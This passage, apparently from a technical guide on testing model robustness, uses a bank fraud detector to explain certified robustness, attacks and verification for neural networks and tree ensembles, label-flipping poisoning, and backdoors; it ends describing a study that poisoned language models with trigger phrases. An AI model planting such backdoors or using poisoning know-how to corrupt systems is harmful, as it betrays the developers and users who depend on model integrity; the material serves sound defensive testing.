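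Rounding can also invalidate a proof. A verifier's proof may assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers. This hardly matters if the lowest possible score is 0.04, but if it is 0.0000001, the proof may not hold on the bank's machines. The tester should therefore ask for a margin for rounding error.

### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large to verify exactly, testers can sometimes use a statistical guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed a method that adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs each copy through the network and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

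If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all noisy copies would get the winning answer, that answer cannot change within an L2 distance of:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, for example, the radius is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

The tester can only estimate p from a sample. Suppose the network classifies all 10,000 noisy copies of a payment as fraud. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 0.32. Even a unanimous result certifies only a limited radius, and about 1 certificate in 1,000 could be wrong.

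The method works with any network because it uses only the network's answers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for L2 changes of up to 0.5. But the guarantee covers the smoothed system, not the original network, so the bank would have to use the noisy vote for every payment. More noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes but makes the answers less accurate.

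The guarantee also may not cover an attacker who makes small changes to every input value. Changing each of 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a total change with an L2 size of about 1.7, well beyond a radius of 0.5.

### How robust current networks are

Most published figures are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for this task and 30 for ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255. Nearly all the strong results come from adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to answer the changed inputs correctly.

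The ten leaderboard models that *Auto-ART* used had robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% with more computing and better synthetic training images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives results for a much smaller network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table compares these figures with the best proofs for the classifiers in the 2026 competition report.

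| Dataset | Largest change to each value | Evidence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Proof | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Proof | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 23.78% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Proof | 28.35% |

The two CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 are for different networks, so the gap between them doesn't mean that attacks missed half the weaknesses. Making the proved network easier to verify reduced its accuracy on unaltered images to only 57.19%. At present, a buyer must choose between a network that does well against known attacks and a less accurate one that comes with proofs of robustness.

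Accuracy at one perturbation limit is also a poor guide to accuracy at another. In the 2025 study, PGD-based training gave a small network 46.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. A training method that needs less computation gave 40.23% at 8/255 but zero at 16/255.

It is unclear how much higher the figures can go. The 2024 study predicted that accuracy would level off even with far more computing. The researchers showed people the altered images that their best network had misclassified, and people got many of them wrong too. The attack had changed those images so much that the original labels were no longer a fair test. Some of the remaining failures therefore come from the perturbation set, not the network. Nobody has agreed on a better set for images. A bank also can't use any of these percentages to predict how its own detector would perform.

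### Agents that choose a series of actions

Some neural networks control agents, systems that choose one action after another. An attacker may be unable to alter what the agent observes but can still act in the same environment. In the board game Go, the perturbation set is then every legal sequence of moves the opponent could play, and pixel limits such as 8/255 don't apply.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The researchers kept KataGo fixed and trained an opponent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for beating KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it generally played poorly.

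The opponent's most effective strategy was to lead KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The same strategy worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. KataGo had played millions of games against itself in training, but strong play is unlikely to produce these positions, so ordinary play did not reveal the weakness.

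KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained opponents beat all the defended programs, even those that resisted the original attack, and mostly used variations on the same ring strategy.

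A developer who fixes an agent has to train a new attacker against the fixed version, because replaying the old attack shows only whether the agent has learned to handle those moves. Go is easier to test than most tasks because its rules are fixed, the winner is clear and the tester can play as many games as the computing budget allows.

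## Testing ensembles

An ensemble's answer depends on how its members' answers combine, so a tester who understands every member can still be wrong about the ensemble. A change to a payment may fool one member without changing the ensemble's answer, and it may be impossible to make alongside the change that fools another member.

### Why testing trees one by one misleads

Suppose three trees vote on each payment and the majority decides:

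- Tree 1 votes fraud if the amount is above 0.7.
- Tree 2 votes fraud if the amount is at most 0.9.
- Tree 3 votes fraud if the age is below 0.55.

All three trees vote fraud on the thief's payment of (0.8, 0.3). Measured separately, their radii are 0.1 for Tree 1, just over 0.1 for Tree 2 and 0.25 for Tree 3. The thief needs two votes, so the tester might report that a change of just over 0.1 gets the payment through.

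No change of that size works. The thief has to lower the amount to get Tree 1's vote and raise it to get Tree 2's, and he can't do both in one payment. So he always needs Tree 3's vote as well, which requires an account with an age of 0.55. The ensemble's true radius is 0.25.

For a vote, this mistake can only underestimate the ensemble's robustness. The thief can't win two votes with a change smaller than the second-smallest radius, so that radius is a lower bound on the ensemble's radius, though it can be far too low, as it is here. Calzavara and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that trees that are fragile on their own can form a robust ensemble.

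The same thing happens with boosted trees, which add scores instead of counting votes. Suppose the three trees add 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to the score when they classify a payment as fraud and subtract the same amounts when they don't. The thief's payment scores 0.9, and he can change each input by up to 0.15. If he lowers the amount to 0.7, the score is −0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.1. If he raises it above 0.9, the score is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3. Both scores are positive, so the ensemble still flags the payment. Adding up each tree's lowest output gives −0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.5, which wrongly suggests that he can succeed, because no single amount produces the lowest output from both of the first two trees.

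Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use this kind of sum as a quick first check, because it requires looking at each leaf only once. If the sum of the worst outputs is acceptable, the tester has proved the property. If not, the tester has to examine the trees together.

### Finding the smallest change exactly

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found the smallest successful change with a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear rules about ordinary numbers and yes-or-no variables (1 or 0). A solver looks for values that obey every rule and make the change as small as possible.

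The three voting trees need three yes-or-no variables:

- p is 1 if the amount is at most 0.7.
- q is 1 if the amount is at most 0.9.
- r is 1 if the age is below 0.55.

An amount of at most 0.7 is also at most 0.9, which gives the first rule, p ≤ q. Tree 1 votes honest when p is 1, Tree 2 when q is 0 and Tree 3 when r is 0. The thief needs two honest votes, so the second rule is:

p + (1 − q) + (1 − r) ≥ 2

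If r were 1, the thief would need p = 1 and q = 0, which the first rule forbids. So r must be 0, the age must be at least 0.55, and the smallest change is 0.25.

Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which adapts this method, explains that the rules must activate exactly one leaf per tree and keep questions about the same input consistent with each other. For boosted trees, the rule about votes becomes a rule about the sum of the active leaves' scores. Testers can add other rules, such as that the thief can't change the card's country.

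The program gives an exact answer if the solver finishes, but the solver may not finish. The problem is NP-hard, as it is for neural networks, because a tree ensemble can also encode a 3-SAT puzzle. Each condition becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. With 50 conditions, an attacker can push the sum of the outputs to 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. According to Calzavara and colleagues, later work found that the problem largely remains hard even when each tree contains a single test.

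Kantchelian and colleagues tried their method on digit recognition and found two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and boosted trees, "extremely susceptible" to evasion. They also made boosted trees harder to evade by adding successful evasions to the training data at every round of boosting, and reported that this did not reduce accuracy.

### Faster attacks

When the solver is too slow, a tester can use a faster attack developed by Kantchelian and colleagues, which computes how changing an input would change the ensemble's output. This attack requires access to the trees and is not guaranteed to find the smallest successful change to the input.

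Black-box attacks also work on trees, but some work better than others. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested several on detectors of malicious network traffic. ZOO, which estimates the slope from small changes to the inputs, evaded a random forest 13.69% of the time, while a boundary attack succeeded 97.93% of the time. On boosted trees, ZOO succeeded 21.96% of the time and the boundary attack 87.86%.

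This is probably partly because a small change seldom crosses a threshold, so ZOO often detects no slope. But the two attacks also had different limits. ZOO could change each input by up to 0.05, while the boundary attack could make a few large changes as long as the total stayed within 1. Before deciding that the forest is weak, a bank would need to know which limit better describes what its thieves can change.

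### Verifying trees through overlapping boxes

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier, VoTE, works with the leaves' boxes instead of linear rules. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so it lies where those leaves' boxes overlap. The ensemble gives the same answer for every input in that overlap.

The three example trees have two leaves each, so there are eight combinations of leaves. Two of them require the amount to be both at most 0.7 and above 0.9. The boxes for those leaves don't overlap, so the verifier can discard both combinations and check only the other six. It goes through the trees in order and abandons a combination as soon as the overlap is empty. It also follows the smaller part of each split first, to reach the empty overlaps sooner.

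Discarding combinations is essential because 25 trees with ten questions on each path could have 2²⁵⁰ of them, a 76-digit number. The researchers tested VoTE on ensembles that predict whether two moving vehicles will collide. The models take six inputs, and the verifier allowed each to change by up to 0.05. Each verification time in the table is the total for all 3,000 test inputs.

| Model | Trees | Most questions on a path | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time |
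|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 20 | 10 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 seconds |
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 286 seconds |
| Random forest | 25 | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 42 minutes |
| Boosted trees | 20 | 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 second |
| Boosted trees | 25 | 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 9 minutes |

Adding five trees to the first forest made it take five times as long to verify. The boosted ensembles were much quicker to verify, partly because their trees had fewer possible combinations. The table also shows that deeper trees were more accurate but less robust. Choosing the most accurate forest would have meant choosing one with a robust accuracy of only 29.6%.

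The researchers suspected that the models had fitted their training data too closely, so they trained new ones with randomly altered copies of each example. Robust accuracy rose by up to 10.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. But the new trees had longer branches, and the largest forest now took almost 15 hours to verify.

VoTE scaled poorly on handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs. It could list every possible combination for four trees, but the researchers stopped it after 72 hours on the fifth. With so many inputs, the trees seldom test the same one, so their boxes nearly always overlap and VoTE can discard few combinations. The researchers then allowed changes only within a square of 5 × 5 pixels at a time. This let them verify 300 small boosted trees in about 26 minutes, with a robust accuracy of 68.6%. The accuracy could be lower against an attacker who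 can change the whole picture.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof about an ensemble. One program might add up the outputs of a forest's trees and then divide by the number of trees, while another divides each output before adding. The two results can round differently, so the verifier should use the same order as the deployed software.

### Ensembles that are easy to verify

Calzavara and colleagues changed how they trained the ensemble instead of improving the verifier. In what they call a large-spread ensemble, if two trees test the same feature, their thresholds must differ by more than twice the most an attacker can change that feature. This keeps attacks on different trees from interfering with each other.

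The thresholds in the example, 0.7 and 0.9, are 0.2 apart. If the thief can change the amount by at most 0.09, the trees meet the condition, because 0.2 is more than twice 0.09. Wherever he starts, he can cross at most one of the thresholds. If he can change the amount by 0.1 or more, the trees no longer meet the condition.

Once an ensemble meets the condition, the tester can safely test its trees one by one. Suppose 101 trees vote and the thief can change every input by up to the limit. The tester counts the trees that the thief could flip individually. If there are at least 51, the thief can flip them all together and get the payment through; otherwise, the tester has proved that he can't. If the limit applies to the total change across all inputs instead, the tester adds up the changes needed to flip the 51 easiest trees and checks whether the sum is within the limit.

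In the researchers' experiments, any two trees from an ordinary forest were enough to break the condition, because they tended to use the same important inputs and often the same thresholds. The training program therefore makes more trees than it needs, selects those that conflict least and moves the remaining thresholds apart.

The table compares ordinary forests with large-spread ones. Each had 101 trees with up to six questions on a path.

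| Task | Largest change to each input | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of clothing | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Two handwritten digits | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Malware | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

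This trade-off is good on the image tasks but much less attractive on the two security tasks. The large-spread malware detector makes six times as many ordinary errors, and the spam detector loses nine percentage points of accuracy to gain one point of robust accuracy. The researchers consider this acceptable because the detectors remain usable, but a bank might not accept the same losses.

The condition is also harder to meet when the attacker can make larger changes. If the thief can change each input by up to 0.1, the thresholds of different trees must be more than 0.2 apart. Since the inputs run from 0 to 1, at most five trees can use the amount and five the age, so a detector with only these two inputs could have no more than ten trees. The method suits models that have many inputs and face attackers who can make only small changes.

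The large-spread forest was much faster to verify. On the digits, the researchers' verifier checked it on every test image in 129 seconds. SILVA, a verifier for ordinary tree ensembles, took about six hours on the ordinary forest with a limit of two minutes per image, and left 168 images unresolved. Raising the limit to ten minutes still left 166 unresolved.

### Large-spread boosted trees

Boosted trees need a different calculation, because the thief has to lower a total score instead of winning votes. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) calculated how much each leaf the thief can reach would lower the score. If there is a separate limit on how far the thief can change each input, the tester takes the reachable leaf in each tree that lowers the score most and adds up the reductions. Suppose a payment scores 0.7 and the thief can lower the outputs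 of three trees by 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The lowest possible score is 0.1, so the detector still flags the payment.

A total budget makes the problem harder. Suppose the thief can change three fields. Attacking one tree would lower the score by 0.5 but use all three changes, while attacking either of two others would lower it by 0.3 and use only one. He should attack those two, which lowers the score by 0.6. Choosing the best set of trees is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers proved that verification with a total budget is still NP-hard, even for large-spread ensembles, but their method was fast for the budgets they tried.

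Boosting also removed most of the loss in accuracy. When each input had its own limit, the large-spread models were as accurate as ordinary boosted trees on all three datasets. With a total budget, they lost at most three percentage points. The researchers think boosting helps because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, including errors that the condition causes.

On the spam data, with changes of up to 0.0008, SILVA could only narrow the ordinary model's robust accuracy to between 0.61 and 0.97 because it ran out of time on many inputs. The large-spread model's robust accuracy could be computed exactly, at 0.96. For 500 inputs and models of equal size, verification took 2,142 seconds with SILVA and 4 seconds with the new method. However, SILVA was sometimes as fast or faster on the digit data, so a tester should try an ordinary verifier before asking developers to retrain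 the model.

An ensemble that is easy to verify is not necessarily more robust. In one clothing test with a total budget, the large-spread model had a robust accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary model. Its main advantage there was that the tester could measure its robustness quickly.

### Glitches

The three voting trees have another weakness, which is that the ensemble's answer can change twice as the amount rises. Suppose the account age is 0.6, so that Tree 3 always votes honest. The ensemble then passes a payment with an amount of 0.7, flags one of 0.8 and passes one of 0.91, although Tree 1 and Tree 2 each change their answer at most once.

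Chandra and colleagues call this a glitch: as one input rises slightly, the model's output jumps and then jumps back. They measure its size as:

size = smaller of the two jumps / distance between the outer points

If fraud counts as 1 and honest as 0, both jumps in the example are 1 and the distance is 0.21, so the size of the glitch is about 4.8. A shorter distance or larger jumps would make the glitch bigger.

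A tester can look for glitches without knowing the right answers. Any detector must change its answer somewhere, so different answers for two similar payments may be normal. It is harder to explain why a detector should flag a payment when an input is 0.70, pass it at 0.71 and flag it again at 0.72. An attacker could also exploit such a gap, because a tiny change would get a fraudulent payment through.

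Some glitches reflect real patterns. If the bank asks for extra identification above a certain amount, thieves may favour payments just below it, and a detector that flags that narrow band is then correct. The tester therefore needs someone who knows the field to review each glitch. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted risk dropped and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased, and three cancer specialists independently confirmed that this was an error.

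Chandra and colleagues searched 15 boosted-tree models for glitches and found them in almost every one. In one model, only one of eight inputs had a glitch, while in another all 16 did. However, the search counted any glitch larger than 0.001, and many of those may be too small to change an answer.

Glitches were less common near real data. The researchers found 34 glitches near 2,200 test points for one public model, compared with 258 places where a small change altered the answer. For three of the ten models in this experiment, they found no glitches near the test points sampled. This is reassuring about ordinary customers but less so about thieves, who can choose payments unlike any in the test set.

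Finding glitches is also NP-hard, but the same kind of mixed-integer program could usually search ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half.

### When members fail together

An ensemble can combine models other than trees, such as three neural networks, or a neural network, a forest and a linear model. Developers often hope that an attack on one member will fail on the others, but it can succeed on them too if the members fail on the same inputs.

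Suppose each of three detectors misses 20% of the thieves' changed payments. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two detectors miss the same payment is:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Suppose a bank combines three fraud detectors by majority vote, and each misses 20% of fraudulent payments. If their misses are independent, the majority misses 10.4%, about half as many as one detector. If all three miss exactly the same payments, the majority misses 20%, which is no better than one detector. The ensemble can also do worse than one detector. Across 100 fraudulent payments, the three detectors make 60 misses in total, so if exactly two detectors miss each missed payment, the majority misses 30%.

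Majority voting among independent detectors reduces misses only if each detector catches more than half of attacks. If each misses 98% of attacks, a majority vote of three misses 99.9%.

Repeated attempts help the thief, as they do with a single detector. If each changed version has an independent 10.4% chance of getting past the majority, at least one of 20 versions will succeed 89% of the time. The tester therefore needs to know whether the thief could make a version that causes a joint failure, as well as how often joint failures occur by chance.

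Transfer attacks give some indirect evidence of how much models' failures overlap. Zhang and colleagues crafted examples against an average of substitute models, then tried them on other detectors. The examples evaded boosted trees, an ensemble of trees and a mixed ensemble about 60% of the time, but evaded a neural network and an ensemble of networks less than 10% of the time. Failures therefore seem to overlap more among some models than others, so it isn't safe to assume that they are either independent or fully shared. When the researchers adjusted the weight of each substitute, the average success rate across the detectors rose to more than 50%.

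### Tests of neural and mixed ensembles

Zhang and colleagues built CARE, a testing platform with 12 security detectors and 15 attacks, and used it on network intrusions, malware and spam. The table gives the percentage of attacks that evaded each detector in the network-intrusion test. The basic iterative method attacks by repeating small gradient steps, much as PGD does, and HopSkipJump is a boundary attack.

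| Detector | Fast gradient sign method | Basic iterative method | PGD | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.48 | 98.48 | 99.48 | 76.56 |
| Ensemble of networks | 98.45 | 57.89 | 98.45 | 65.61 |
| Decision tree | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 99.74 |
| Random forest | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 97.93 |
| Ensemble of tree models | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 99.74 |
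| Mixed ensemble | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 96.64 |
| Logistic regression | 6.20 | 6.20 | 6.20 | 39.79 |

The 57.89% in the second column, which makes the ensemble of networks look much safer than the single network, probably reflects a poor search. The fast gradient sign method takes only a single step, yet it evaded the ensemble 98.45% of the time.

Under the HopSkipJump attack, the ensemble of networks has a modest advantage over a single network, but the tree and mixed ensembles have almost none over their single counterparts. The mixed ensemble's result is the most surprising, since combining different model families is supposed to make the models less likely to fail together. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ensembles can't guarantee robustness, and the table supports this conclusion.

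They also describe logistic regression as the most robust model. The 6.20% figure should be roughly accurate for changes of up to 0.05, because the fast gradient sign method is exact for linear models. However, two other attacks, which could concentrate their total budget for changes on a few inputs, evaded the same model 98.44% of the time. The model is therefore robust to small changes across all inputs but not to large changes in a few, which a thief may find easier to make.

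Attackers can also adapt to the ensemble, so combining weak defences doesn't necessarily produce a strong one. When Zhang and colleagues combined two attacks and tuned the weight of each against the target, they evaded the ensembles more than half the time on every dataset in that test. They cite He and colleagues, who found in 2017 that adaptive attackers could easily create adversarial examples against ensemble defences.

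Adversarial training did better. Detectors trained this way resisted more than 95% of the attacks they had trained against, with little loss of ordinary performance, but the protection did not extend reliably to other attacks. The researchers report that their own version, which trains on several attacks with tuned weights, resists them together. This is promising, but they tested the defence with their own platform, and a new attack designed against the defence might succeed more often.

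### What makes a combination stronger

According to Calzavara and colleagues, research on certified ensembles found that combining models helps if and only if the members' gradients point in different directions and the members give the right answer by a large margin.

A pair of linear detectors shows why direction matters. One scores a payment as amount − 0.5 and the other as 0.6 − age. Both give the thief's payment a score of 0.3, so each has a radius of 0.3. Their average is:

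score = 0.5 × amount − 0.5 × age + 0.05

This score is also 0.3. If the thief has an L2 limit, which covers his total change, he has to divide that change between the two inputs, so the radius rises to 0.3 / √0.5, or about 0.42. If both detectors had used the amount in the same way, the radius would still be 0.3.

But this gain disappears if the thief has a separate limit for each input, because he can then make the largest allowed change to both, and the average has a radius of 0.3 again. Using different inputs only helps if he has to choose between them. Under separate limits, fooling the members has to require opposite changes to the same input, as it does for Trees 1 and 2 with the amount.

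### How to test an ensemble

A tester should start with the complete ensemble, including the rule that combines the members' answers, because the rule can matter as much as the members. The table shows how many changed payments get past three detectors that each miss 20% of them.

| The ensemble flags a payment if | Independent misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags it | 0.8% | 20% |
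| At least two flag it | 10.4% | 20% |
| All three flag it | 48.8% | 20% |

The first rule looks best but also blocks the most honest customers. If each detector wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest payments and the errors are independent, the ensemble wrongly blocks almost 1.5%, or almost three times the bank's limit of 0.5%.

Averaging can also give a different answer from voting. Suppose three detectors put the probability of fraud at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and the bank flags payments above 0.5. A majority vote flags this payment, but the average is 0.43, so the bank lets it through. Under averaging, a thief may only have to make one detector very confident that he is honest. The tester should look for payments like this, and should switch off one detector to see how the rule handles a missing answer.

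The tests can then go in this order:

1. **Try to prove the answer.** For tree ensembles, run an exact verifier with a time limit on each payment, and count the payments it proves safe, the ones it finds an attack for and the ones it leaves unresolved.
2. **Attack the combined answer.** Run a boundary attack on whatever remains. If all the members are neural networks, also follow the gradient of their average score. A majority vote has no useful gradient of its own, so the tester can attack the average and then send each changed payment through the real vote.
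3. **Attack through substitutes.** Train a few models from different families, attack them together and try the results on the ensemble.
4. **Test the members.** Send every payment that evaded the ensemble through each detector separately, and record which ones missed it.

The last step explains a failure but can't replace the others. Suppose that, of 100 changed payments, 20 fool the first detector, 20 fool the second, and 18 fool both. If the detectors failed independently, only about four payments would fool both. The large overlap suggests that they rely on the same inputs or learned the same mistake, so the bank might retrain one of them on different fields.

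When an ensemble's members change, the tester has to attack the new ensemble from scratch, because an attacker would look for any weaknesses the new members still share.

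## Testing the integrity of training data and stored models

In the tests so far, the thief changes only his own payment and leaves the model alone. An insider or a dishonest supplier could instead alter the training data or the stored model, which is a failure of artefact integrity rather than output integrity. The bank then has three questions to answer, and each needs its own test:

- Has anybody altered the data or the model file since the bank approved it?
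- If somebody slipped in a certain number of false records, how much harm would they do?
- Does the finished model contain a backdoor?

Passing one of these tests doesn't show that a system would pass the others. For example, a detector that withstands 200 false labels in its training data can still be compromised if somebody replaces the stored model file.

### Provenance records and signatures

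A provenance record lists where each batch of data came from, who labelled it and which training runs used it. The bank can hash each batch when it arrives and sign the record. If somebody relabels a fraud afterwards, the batch no longer matches its original hash. The record also lets the bank find everything a dishonest analyst labelled and retrain without it.

A tester can evaluate these checks by trying to get past them. On a copy of the system, the tester might relabel one payment, delete another, change one byte of the model file, sign a file with the wrong key, and replace the current model with last year's. The last of these is the easiest to overlook. The old model has a valid signature, so the server will reject it only if it also checks the version. Each alteration should stop the training run or prevent the model from loading, because a warning in a log may go unread for weeks.

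Provenance gives less assurance for data and models from outside the bank, because a matching hash shows only that the bank has the file the publisher released. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models that AI developers rely on.

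Model files can also carry ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide code in a file so that it runs as soon as a computer loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code, but a backdoor learned in training consists only of numbers, so a backdoored model can pass the scan. The bank should check the signature and scan the file before loading it, and test for backdoors separately.

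### The retraining experiment

To find out how much harm poisoned data would do, the tester can poison a copy of the data and retrain:

1. Choose the attacker and the share of the data he controls, such as the labels that one analyst assigns, and write it down as a number of records too.
2. Train several clean models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.
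3. Alter the chosen records in a copy of the data, in whatever way best serves the attacker's aim.
4. Retrain with the same settings and seeds.
5. Compare the poisoned models with the clean ones, both on all payments and on the payments the attacker cares about.
6. Repeat with more and fewer records, to find where the harm passes the bank's limit.

Suppose the test set contains 10,000 frauds, of which 100 involve newly issued foreign cards. The clean detectors miss 300 frauds, including 4 on those cards. After an insider relabels some frauds of this kind in the training data as honest, the retrained detectors miss 340, including 44 on those cards. The overall miss rate has risen only from 3% to 3.4%, which might be chance if the clean runs also differ by a few tenths of a point, but the miss rate on newly issued foreign cards has risen from 4% to 44%.

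The experiment gives a lower bound on the harm that the chosen number of records can do, because better-chosen records might do more. How much more harm they could do depends partly on the algorithm family.

### Poisoning decision trees

Decision tree training commonly uses 2fh / (f + h) to measure how mixed a group of f frauds and h honest payments is. The measure is zero if the group contains only one kind. For each possible question, training adds the measures of the two groups the question would create, then picks the question with the lowest total.

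Suppose the training data contains 100 frauds and 100 honest payments. A question about the amount puts 80 frauds and 20 honest payments on one side and the rest on the other. A question about account age puts 79 frauds and 21 honest payments on one side and the rest on the other. An insider then takes some frauds that involve large amounts and old accounts and labels them honest.

| False labels | Total for the amount question | Total for the age question | Question at the root |
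|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0 | 66.4 | Amount |
| 1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | Tie |
| 2 | 66.3 | 64.0 | Age |

Changing two labels out of 200 changed the root, so training now builds every later question from different groups of payments. This happened because the two questions were nearly tied. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) points out that flipping one label is unlikely to change the root of a tree trained on many records. It is more likely to change a question lower down, where the choice depends on fewer records. A tree with a different root can still give the same answers, since splitting payments by age and then amount can produce the same groups as splitting them by amount and then age. The tester should therefore compare the trees' answers as well as their questions.

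Timber is an attack on decision trees that searches for the most damaging training labels to flip. Testing every choice of 10 labels out of 1,000 would take about 2.6 × 10²³ retrainings. A more practical greedy search flips each label in turn, retrains the tree, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most and repeats. With 5,000 records and 500 flips, this could still require training 2.5 million trees. Timber finds the same flips but works out in advance which labels could change the question at each node, so it retrains only the branch that a flip affects. On one dataset it took 1 hour 41 minutes, whereas the greedy search had not finished after ten hours.

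The researchers attacked small random forests by flipping 10% of the training labels. The table gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. One defence relabels records whose labels differ from those of most of their nearest neighbours. The other trains many models on small subsets of the data and combines their votes.

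| Dataset | Clean data | Poisoned by Timber | With neighbour check | With voting on subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The defences reversed nearly all the damage on the breast-cancer data, but that task is so easy that a tree with a single split scores 0.95. On Musk2 they recovered at most a third of the loss, even though the researchers had tuned them for the best performance.

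These conditions are pessimistic for the bank, because the attacker knows all the training data and settings, and 10% is a lot of labels for one insider to flip. On Musk2, a faster variant of Timber lowered the score to 0.34, while the best attack that ignored how trees are built lowered it only to 0.49. A tester who ignores the algorithm when choosing which labels to flip will therefore probably make the forest look safer than it is. Timber is designed to lower overall accuracy, and Calzavara and colleagues leave attacks on particular inputs to future work. An insider who wants only new foreign cards to get through might need to flip far fewer labels.

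### Proving that poisoning cannot change a tree's answer

In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) addressed this problem with a tool called Antidote. They assume that an attacker may have added up to n records to the training data and that nobody knows which. An answer is safe if removing any n records would not change it.

The paper's small example has 13 points, each black or white, and a tree that asks one question. A new point falls in a group of 7 white and 2 black points, so the tree answers white. If an attacker had added any two of the 13 points, removing them would leave the same question as a best choice and the white share of the group between 5/7 and 1, so the tree would still answer white. Checking this by brute force would require training 92 trees.

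Antidote calculates ranges like this one for each question on the input's path down the tree, so it doesn't have to build the trees. As with ranges passed through a neural network, a failed proof doesn't mean an attack exists.

The researchers tested Antidote on five datasets: one on iris flowers, two on breast tumours, and two versions of a set of 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens. For decision trees with up to two questions on each path, Antidote proved that 38 of 100 test digits were safe against 64 added images, or about 0.5% of the training set. Those proofs took about 13 minutes each on average. Antidote also proved that one digit was safe against 192 added images.

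The method becomes much slower as trees get deeper. On black-and-white digits, with 64 added images, the average time rose from 0.3 seconds for trees with one question on a path to 933 seconds for trees with four. The researchers didn't test deeper trees, and many fraud detectors would be deeper than that. The guarantee also covers only added records. An insider who relabels a fraud removes a true record and adds a false one, so an Antidote proof gives no protection against Timber.

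### Planting backdoors in neural networks

If the insider wants to plant a backdoor, the retraining experiment needs different measures. For the earlier trigger, an amount of exactly 0.777, the tester adds some frauds of that amount labelled as honest and retrains the detector. The tester then measures how many frauds of 0.777 get through, how many frauds of about 0.775 the detector still flags, and how well it classifies all other transactions. If the backdoor works, many frauds of 0.777 get through but the other two measures hardly change, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss it.

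Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each combination of settings. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. These documents were meant to make a model output gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

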